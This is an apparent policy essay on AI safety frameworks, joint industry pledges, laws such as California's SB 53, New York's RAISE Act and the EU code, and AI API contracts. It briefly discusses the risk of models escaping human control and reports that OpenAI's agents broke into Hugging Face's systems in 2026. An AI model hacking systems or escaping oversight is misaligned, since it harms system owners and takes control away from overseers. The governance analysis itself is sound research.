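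The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a competitor's chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice once in every million. A more careful company's chatbot has 20 million conversations a day and gives such advice once in every 10 million. Together they produce 10 + 2 = 12 dangerous answers a day. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to the competitor's level, the total rises to 10 + 20 = 30. But safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes and mostly don't cover accidents like these.

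The third condition is hardest to meet for loss of control, a risk that frameworks do cover, because the presence of one unsafe model is no reason to think a second is harmless. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. The models could also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

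These objections don't rule out every use of a competitor provision. If an equally capable model is free to download, widely known and easy to run without safeguards, an extra filter on a paid service may prevent little misuse. The argument for relaxing safeguards is much weaker when the competitor's model is secret or when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

### How small increases add up

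A series of decisions can raise risk substantially even if each company measures its own contribution correctly. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". In an invented example, total risk starts at 100 units, and six companies each relax their safeguards once a year. Each does so only if it would raise the current total by no more than 5%, an increase the company considers small.

| Decisions so far | Increase from the latest decision | Total risk |
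|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 105 |
| 6 (one year) | 5% | 134 |
| 12 (two years) | 5% | 180 |
| 18 (three years) | 5% | 241 |

After three years the total has more than doubled, although every company has kept within its 5% limit. A fixed limit of 105 units on the total would have allowed only the first decision. The 5% is arbitrary, and the total would not rise if companies allowed no increase. But Anthropic's 2024 clause relied on the increase being "small", and OpenAI's requires only that it not "meaningfully" raise the overall risk, and neither word sets a limit that an outsider could check.

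If companies only have to keep their safeguards better than the weakest developer's, one company without that rule can still lower the floor for everyone. Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a sixth scores 50. The five can drop to 51. If the sixth then drops to 30, they can drop to 31. The floor would hold if all six companies followed the rule, since none could go below the others.

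This could happen quickly. In the earlier model of twenty firms, no company wanted to change first, but once enough had changed, the rest gained by following. A competitor provision makes following easier because the company has already told the public it might. Open models can have an especially wide effect. If Meta releases one after deciding that it adds little risk, Microsoft's 2025 wording lets Microsoft count that model among the tools already available.

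Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. If one of Anthropic's safety practices attracted a new recruit, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This pressure may work for practices that help a company recruit or sell, but it gives a company less reason to keep an expensive safeguard that outsiders can't see.

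A fixed baseline would prevent creep, and Anthropic uses one for part of its policy. To judge whether a model could replace scarce experts in biological weapons, it compares against a world with only the best models of 2023, so other companies' later releases can't make the model look less dangerous. But the baseline determines only whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the decision to go ahead can still take competitors into account.

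Companies that lower their safeguards may also face lawsuits. Williams and colleagues compare these companies to mine owners who expose the same worker to asbestos. Some courts would hold each owner liable even if it argued that the others would have made the worker ill anyway. A company that once had a safeguard would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Whether anyone has used the provision

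Williams and colleagues name no company that had invoked a competitor provision by October 2025. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge any use of its provision, and for Astra it announced stronger safeguards instead.

Use of the other clauses would be much harder to detect. Under OpenAI's clause, the company lowers the required safeguards after a model crosses a threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model that adds nothing to what others offer never reaches the critical threshold, so Meta has no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce. Microsoft and Amazon could likewise discount a capability during testing. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence about OpenAI, but weak evidence about Meta, Microsoft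 and Amazon.

Anthropic's competitor commitments became more relevant in November 2026, when it announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner notes that the announcement was based on expected future models, but the commitments to delay cover models Anthropic will "imminently develop" as well as existing ones. They apply only if Anthropic has the required evidence about competitors.

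When Anthropic slowed down later that month, it also introduced a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Its policy allows this, since Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

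Anthropic removed its promise to pause, using much the same argument about competitors as its 2024 exception, so it did not need the exception to avoid pausing.

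## Joint pledges made by AI companies to governments

An AI company has less reason to fear a careless competitor if that competitor has made the same promise. A joint pledge could therefore give each company reason to expect the others to act, as did the meetings that finally persuaded the bond lawyers in October 2014. Governments have announced several such pledges since 2023, and comparing them shows whether early wording is kept when a different government runs the process.

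### Four pledges, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies. On July 21, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the next pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

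President Trump and six companies announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a White House meeting on September 29, 2026. Earlier that month, King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks and published ten principles on December 4.

| Pledge | Who produced the text | Time taken | Companies | Duration and enforcement |
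|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Biden administration and the companies | Under three months from the May meeting | 7, then 15, then 16 | Until similar regulation takes effect; no monitoring |
| Seoul, 2024 | British and South Korean governments and the companies | Under seven months from the previous summit | 16, later 20 | Framework due by the next summit; no penalty |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Trump administration and the companies | No drafting period reported | 6 | Deadlines added in December; no penalty announced |
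| Dumfries House, 2026 | Ditchley Foundation, with participants | 11 weeks | Participants from at least 6 | No penalty or monitoring |

Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had also signed in 2023. The sixth was xAI, which some reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* refers to "signatories", citing the BBC. But Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed, and quotes an OpenAI executive saying "we welcome" the principles. If companies only welcomed the principles, they can abandon them without breaking a promise.

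### Which words carried over

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in 2024, reuse nearly all eight headings from the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. Both pledges commit companies to "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Both also call for "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The wording is too similar to have been written independently.

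The Seoul text copies headings from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* without the explanations beneath them. Under the White House commitments, companies must limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, and must run a programme to detect insider threats. The Seoul text leaves out both details. It also drops the references to bias and privacy from the heading on research into social risks.

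| Pledge | Testing | Outside review | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Independent experts help with red-teaming, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting flaws | Restricted access, secure storage and detection of insider threats |
| Seoul, 2024 | Same phrase, plus risk assessment before deployment | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Same heading, no details |
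| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | Independent audits, and a board committee that reviews compliance | Not among the four reported points |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | Not in the ten headings | Not in the ten headings | Not in the ten headings |

The Seoul text also added a much more demanding promise. Companies would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Neither of the 2026 texts is reported to include such a promise.

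By 2026 most of the earlier vocabulary had disappeared. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan based on "robust internal controls" and audits, with staff authorized to stop models from hacking into other systems. The Dumfries principles have even more general headings, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense".

Some of this change reflects a new danger. In 2023, the drafters were worried about thieves stealing a model. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so companies and governments were more worried about what a model might do by itself. That explains the new promise about hacking, but not why the promise to secure model weights disappeared, since a stolen model could also be used to hack.

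The obligations have therefore grown on outside review and shrunk on protecting model weights and reporting to the public. Outside review went from experts taking part in tests to a company hiring an auditor. The promise to protect weights became less detailed in Seoul and then disappeared. In 2023, companies promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the reviews described in 2026 go to a committee of the company's board.

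A pledge's scope can matter as much as its requirements. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The Seoul text covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

Suppose the industry's best model scores 90 on some test of ability, a company's best scores 60, and the company is about to release one that scores 75. Of the July, September and Seoul wordings, only September's covers the new model. If the new model scored 90, the Seoul wording would cover it too, but the July wording still wouldn't, because the model would only equal the industry's best. Meta's 2025 deletion excluded models that only equal the best, making its framework narrower than the Seoul pledge.

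The early wording does not appear to have locked in later pledges. The White House rewrote the scope within two months, and a new administration wrote its own pledge that reused little of the old wording. The drafters in Seoul probably copied the 2023 headings because many of the same companies had already accepted them, which made agreement easier.

### What became of the 2023 promise

Companies intended the 2023 commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this did not undo the companies' commitments. Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026, so the commitments appear to remain in effect.

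A company could argue that California's Senate Bill 53 or the European Union's AI Act ended at least part of the pledge, since the text doesn't specify federal regulation. Neither law covers all eight commitments, but the word "substantially" leaves it unclear how much a law must cover, and the companies said only that they "intend" to continue. No court or agency is responsible for deciding whether the pledge still applies.

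According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their separate agreements with the government to fit Trump's priorities for AI. Those agreements required continuing cooperation, so both sides had a reason to update them. The joint pledge, by contrast, required no reports to the government, so the new administration could ignore it. Its text remains unchanged on the archived Biden White House website, but that is little evidence of whether anyone still follows it.

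### What sixteen companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the signatories had kept their 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text, such as "external red-teaming". They then searched what each of the sixteen companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave the company one point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence.

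OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the paper. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score is weaker evidence than the others of whether it would keep its commitments.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, or 8 of 48 possible points (three indicators for each company). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned all eight points. The other eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, which finished in the top six overall.

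A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of weight security. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and the 2023 text didn't require them to publish anything about weight security. Some signatories, such as companies that mostly use other developers' models, had few weights to protect. The score is therefore strong evidence that outsiders couldn't tell how well the eleven companies protected their weights, but only weak evidence that those companies were careless.

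Wang and colleagues consider it a design flaw that the White House obtained public promises without creating any way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show compliance, assign duties according to what each company does, and require public reports, for example after six months. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the pledge had changed anything, because a company might have done the same work without it.

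Ee and O'Brien had identified another gap in 2023. The companies promised to test their models but didn't say how the results would affect a decision to release one. A company could run thorough tests, find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

### Late and missing frameworks after Seoul

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether it had done so. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft finished theirs just before the deadline, which helps explain why their competitor provisions appeared almost simultaneously.

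Other companies were late. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit. It said it would publish an updated version within three months, but did not do so until August. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Some of the other eight may have published documents that METR didn't count.

Signatories had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve published frameworks, so fewer than half of all signatories had clearly kept that promise.

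The signatories had also agreed to explain publicly any changes to their approaches, "including their reasons". Zhu found gaps in companies' explanations, which suggests that several did not fully keep this pledge, although some of the unmentioned edits may have been too small to count as a change of approach.

Another weakness of the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks is that each company sets its own threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all since weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally. They didn't have to renegotiate the Seoul text to do so, because the promise gets its practical meaning from each company's own policies.

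### Promises that are only "morally binding"

Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). He meant "morally binding" as praise, but the main objection to the accord is that it is only morally binding, since the White House announced no penalty for a company that breaks its pledges. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

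Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). A pledge can also do harm if it leads the public or lawmakers to believe that companies have dealt with a problem when they haven't. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

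Defenders of pledges have some good evidence that pledges lead to further measures. Five days after the July 2023 announcement, four of the signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, which matched their promise to create or join a body for sharing safety practices. The Seoul pledge led many companies to write safety frameworks, and California lawmakers later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. They might have done so without the Seoul pledge, but requiring a document is easier when most of the affected companies have already written one.

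A pledge also gives critics something to quote. Thesis9 points out that if a company endorses human accountability and later removes every way to appeal to a human, people can show the gap between its words and its conduct. This works better for precise promises, because it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to regard prudence as common sense.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start". It is less clear what will follow. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

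The government has at least continued to work on the accord. In October, its AI task force adopted a charter that allows 120 days to answer questions about how to handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of risks including biosecurity and the control of models. The Biden administration's pledge had no comparable follow-up on whether companies complied.

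On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

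These dates make the accord stronger than it was in September, and the companies accepted them after only two months. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says any consequences for missing one are unknown, and Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will have more trouble judging the audit because the companies have agreed on a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit.

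In August 2026, leading companies accepted a voluntary framework under which the government could review their most advanced models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration didn't plan to publish it. Unless the text is published, journalists and researchers can't hold companies to it, and smaller developers can't copy its wording.

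## Laws built on company frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have built legal duties around the safety framework, a type of document that AI companies invented for their own use. A company that breaks its own framework in California now risks a fine, not just the criticism it would risk by breaking a joint pledge. How far these laws entrench early promises depends on what their drafters took from the companies and how easily a company can still edit its framework.

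### What lawmakers took from the companies

California's legislature acknowledged that it got the idea for Senate Bill 53 from AI companies. The bill, which became law on September 29, 2025, describes safety frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. The full text, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), adds that some developers reported too little, so the state would make reporting compulsory.

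The table matches elements that METR found in company frameworks to legal duties. New York's RAISE Act follows California's list almost exactly. The EU's duties come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Element of company frameworks | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Define measurable tiers, with at least one that the model hasn't reached |
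| Safeguards on deployment | Describe how the company applies them | Describe the safeguards each tier needs |
| Security for model weights | Describe the practices for unreleased weights | Meet a security goal, unless a downloadable model is more capable |
| Conditions for halting | None | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Accountability | Describe internal governance | Assign responsibility for each risk process |
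| Updating the policy | Review it every year and justify material changes | Assess it at least every year and record every change |

The American laws leave out conditions for halting development or deployment, although most of the frameworks METR compared had them. California only requires a company to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Its legislature therefore required most of the outline that the frameworks share, but not the promise to halt, which is likely to burden companies most.

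Politics partly explains why these laws resemble company frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, found that bills close to industry practice passed while more demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left out this requirement. Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. Anthropic published its own proposal for legislators during these debates.

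Voluntary texts do not always become law. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, contrasts two American examples. A voluntary cybersecurity framework from 2014 became compulsory for federal agencies three years later because the government could enforce it through existing audits and budgets. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had no such means of enforcement, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

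### California's duty to follow one's own policy

The framework duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model above a certain size. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. Besides those in the table, the subjects include industry standards, outside assessment, safety incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company.

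The law requires developers to have a framework, but not to meet a standard. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

One company might promise in its framework not to release a model until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards, while another writes that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate". Both have described how they use third parties, as the law requires. But if both release a model without consulting anyone, only the first has broken the law, by not following its own framework.

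The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also helps expose breaches. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, and it protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report violations.

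The statute is stricter than many company policies about dangerous information that competitors' models already provide. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't exempt a risk by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions. Several companies' competitor provisions rely on roughly that argument.

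A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define the phrase. The text also doesn't clearly forbid a company from dropping a safeguard on June 1, releasing a model on June 10 and explaining the change on June 30. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, either. A company could cite its competitors' weaker rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, and apparently still comply.

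### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 after negotiating an amendment for lawmakers to pass the following year. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

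The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with text taken largely from California's law. The introductory findings also follow California's closely. California's legislature had praised AI's potential in "wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the reference to wildfires but changes "climate science" to "climate modeling". The ten subjects appear in the same order, and the thirty-day rule is the same.

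Some edits strengthened the text. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator can make rules, including further reporting requirements. That could make vague frameworks harder to defend, because the office could ask companies for more without new legislation.

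Other changes weakened New York's original bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

This copying resembles that of bond lawyers who valued uniform terms, but the motive may be different. One framework can now meet most of the requirements of both laws, which saves companies money and makes their policies easier to compare. The copying also spread California's decision not to set a standard.

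### Europe asks for an acceptable level of risk

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts then drafted a code, published on July 10, 2025, that explains how to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

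The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the companies' structure of thresholds and safeguards, but requires more at each step. A company must define measurable risk tiers, estimate when its models will reach the next one, and explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

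This is closer to a duty to meet a standard, although the company still writes the criteria and applies them first. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, sees the company's reasoning and can question it. Under the code, companies should also interpret each term in light of its purpose, which makes loopholes in the wording harder to exploit.

Frameworks must also be "state-of-the-art", which the code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Taken literally, this would stop a company from just copying its competitors and would require it to improve as they did. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored fell well short of the best practices already in use. But the phrase is general, so how much it demands depends on enforcement. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the drafters removed detail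 about what frameworks should contain and relied more on principles. The Commission could not begin enforcing the Act's duties for these models until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Each time a company updates its framework, it must add a changelog entry with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. It must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year after a model goes on sale, the company must assess whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it, a record California does not require.

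### Wording that returns to the companies

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated on November 18, 2025, is written as the policy of an imaginary AI company. It shows what a framework written for both SB 53 and the EU code might look like, and it draws on those two texts and on METR's own comparison of company policies. Both texts were already final, so the example could not have been a template for them.

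Companies could use the document as a template because it has blanks to fill in, is available as an editable file, and can be copied by anyone without permission. It is unclear whether any company has done so. METR warns that it does not believe the sample is state-of-the-art or reduces risk to an acceptable level. If hurried drafters copied it anyway, they could turn an illustration into a standard term, and they would probably leave out METR's doubts.

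The evidence is clearer that statutory wording has reached a company's own document. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for regulatory compliance, and Zhu found that its promise to justify material changes within thirty days follows California's law almost word for word. Anthropic also promises a changelog, which California doesn't require. But it has removed the framework's three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

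If SB 53 covers only Anthropic's separate compliance framework, the company may have no legal duty to keep a promise that appears only in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

### How one number outlived its source

The clearest example of early wording persisting in AI law is the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on certain powerful models. Until the Commerce Department could define those models, the order would cover any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ of these basic calculations a second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold.

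President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but the temporary number remained in use.

| Text | Computing threshold | Other test of size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, until the Commerce Department set its own | None for these models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| New York's original bill, June 2025 | 10²⁶ | More than $100 million in computing costs | Replaced in March 2026 |
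| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue for the framework duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's amended law, March 2026 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California and New York repeated the order's phrase exactly. New York replaced the original cost test, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes, but kept the computing threshold, so drafters were willing to edit the wording around the number. A different number was also possible, since the EU chose 10²⁵, a tenth as much, as its threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

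Legislators may have kept the 10²⁶ threshold because they started from earlier texts, because they wanted uniform rules, or because they and the companies preferred a law that covered few models. The record of bills isn't enough to tell which of these reasons applied.

The number of calculations is a proxy for dangerous abilities, which are harder to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that no longer serves its purpose. The article's closest historical parallel is the American limit on exporting supercomputers. In 1991 the government restricted exports of machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that it raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by 2000. By then anyone could link cheap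 computers together to exceed any limit, yet the government kept using the same measure until 2006 because officials found it easier to change the limit than to abandon the measure.

The threshold for AI could become outdated in two ways. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve the requirement each year. In two years a developer could produce it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover the model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring harmless models above the threshold. The article reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

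Caputo raised a related problem early in 2025, when he argued that companies were getting less from larger initial training runs and more from models that spend longer reasoning about each answer. SB 53 partly deals with this, because it counts the computing power used in later training, including reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses when it answers.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that a company can calculate before training begins whether a model will cross it, whereas nobody can be sure in advance how dangerous the model will be. A speed limit is a similar compromise, since speed is only a rough measure of how dangerously someone is driving. California's revenue test also exempts small companies from the framework duties, even if computing becomes cheap.

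The article recommends regular reviews, and from January 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a new state body update the bill's definition of a covered model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If the department recommends a new threshold and legislators keep the old one without defending it, lock-in will be a more convincing explanation than preference.

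### What the law holds in place

The best argument for these laws is that they stop a company from quietly ignoring its promises. Before 2026, a company that found a safeguard inconvenient could skip it without telling anyone. In California it must now either follow the safeguard or change the framework and publish the change with an explanation. That creates a record for regulators, journalists and employees even if the company drops the safeguard.

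But the law still lets a company weaken a promise by replacing "will" with "may", and the threat of a fine gives it a new reason to do so. There is no sign yet that this has made weakening more common. In Zhu's sample, 78% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them in three revisions completed before California's law took effect, compared with 72% in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but it clearly didn't stop the weakening, and companies were no more open about their changes than before. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, which would expose weaker promises but not forbid them.

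A law can also make a modest practice look sufficient. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so existing practice becomes part of the standard for what companies should do. The law also bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on the subject. A company could cite its published framework as proof that it had done what society asked.

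The statute limits that defence. Its duties add to those under other laws, so a company that followed its framework could still be sued for negligence. Other states can also require more. Illinois has approved a bill, SB 315, that resembles California's law but makes outside evaluation compulsory. An early statute can therefore serve as a base for stronger ones, though New York used California's partly to weaken its own bill.

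### Laws that changed before they applied

Legal wording is harder to edit than a company policy, but not always by much. New York replaced the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it and nine months before it was due to take effect. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review reports. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those the code of practice covers, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images. For the code, a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommended scheduled reviews, perhaps every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes.

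In the United States, Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would replace state rules it considers cumbersome.

Three major bills pending in Congress in early December would instead create a federal regulator and allow the government to block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would preserve stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms.

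Any of the three would change what a company can achieve through its wording. Under SB 53, a company that defines its thresholds loosely can release a model without breaking the law. If a regulator could block that release anyway, a loose definition would protect the company much less.

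## Contracts to buy AI: commercial terms and military use

A customer can also hold an AI company to a promise if their contract includes it. A contract that neither side can change alone should protect early wording better than a company policy does, but most customers accept terms that the AI company wrote and can revise. The US government is one of the few buyers powerful enough to dictate terms to its suppliers, and in 2026 it tried to use that power to remove the limits they had set on its use of their models.

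### What AI companies promise ordinary customers

Most businesses use advanced AI models by sending requests over the internet to a provider, which can change or withdraw the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) analysed the public terms and documentation of six providers as they stood on October 29, 2026. In their contracts, all six reserved the right to change or discontinue the service, and none guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The table shows the practice of five of them.

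| Provider | Notice promised in documentation | Notice given for a model in the study | What the contract provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months | Customers may leave if OpenAI materially reduces what the service does |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months | Google may end a service at any time without liability |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months | "Reasonable" notice, with no number of days |
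| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service | Either the notice period or the model can change, since the 60 days are not in the contract |

The specific promises are in documentation, which a provider can edit as easily as a safety framework. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Facchini could compare a promise with what happened in only these two cases, so they don't show how often providers give less notice than they promised.

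A provider can also change a model's safeguards without changing the model's name. Anthropic promises that a fixed model name will always refer to the same model, but the promise doesn't cover safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. A provider needs some of this freedom, because a contract that ruled out all changes would stop it from fixing a dangerous flaw. But the same freedom would let it remove a filter, and a customer might learn of the change only by checking the provider's website.

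Such changes can make a customer's safety tests out of date. Facchini asked models to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. An OpenAI model favoured graduates of elite universities in both September 2025 and September 2026. Its name stayed the same, but by the second test the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different.

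New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. Suppose an employer completes its audit on January 10 and the provider retires the model on June 1. The employer could keep citing the audit for seven months after the model is retired.

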